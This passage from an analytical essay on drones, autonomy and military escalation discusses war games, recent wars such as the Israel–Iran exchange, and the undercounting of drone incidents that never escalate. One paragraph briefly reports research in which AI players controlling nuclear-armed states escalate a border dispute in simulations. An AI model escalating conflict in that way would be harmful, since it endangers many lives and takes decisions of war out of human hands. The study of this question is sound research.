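5. China fired missiles at the Japanese and American fleets, which withdrew after suffering some damage and casualties.

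In this account, speed matters less than confusion and the lower stakes of attacking machines. China could sink an uncrewed ship and shoot down uncrewed aircraft without killing anyone, but its opponents eventually responded by killing a crew. Lin-Greenberg's players lost only one drone, while these players faced several attacks in a row. He accepts that repeated losses could bring a harsher response. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people do most of the fighting. Because this was one game with one group of players, it shows that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

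Recent wars hardly test the claim about machine speed. People chose the targets of most drones, and a Shahed takes hours to arrive. Israel took a little over five days to respond to Iran's attack in April 2024, and Russia took about as long to launch what it called its response to Spiderweb. Leaders had time to consult allies, assess the damage and choose a target. Testing the claim would require two rivals whose autonomous weapons reacted to each other before a war began.

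More war games could help, although games in which software replaces the players have their own problems. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and argue that researchers still don't know what causes the escalation seen in such games. The paper is about AI that advises or replaces leaders, not software that guides a drone to its target.

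### Crises that nobody counts

Researchers hear much more about crises that become wars than about those that don't. Suppose four of a year's 200 drone incidents lead to serious fighting. A researcher who relies on news reports might find all four but only 16 of the others, and would conclude that 20 percent of incidents escalate when the real figure is 2 percent. Drone losses are especially easy to overlook, because a government can keep quiet about a missing machine more easily than about a captured pilot. Blagden points out a similar problem with using wars to study the balance between attack and defense, since in every war at least one side thought fighting was worth the risk.

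The bias can also run the other way, because drones will look safer than they are if governments send them only on missions where they expect little trouble. Lin-Greenberg replies that China flies them over disputed seas and the United States has flown them near Russia, and that no government can control how its rival reacts. These flights show that governments use drones when the stakes are high, but not that they would have sent crewed aircraft on the same missions, which a fair comparison requires. His war games avoid the problem by assigning drones or crewed aircraft at random, but the players knew that nobody would die.

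Drones may also have prevented some wars without anyone knowing. A drone watching a border can reveal troops gathering for an attack, and the attacker may give up once it has lost surprise. To measure any of these effects, researchers would need a list of border crossings and shootdowns involving both crewed and uncrewed aircraft, including those that did not escalate, but governments keep many of these incidents secret.
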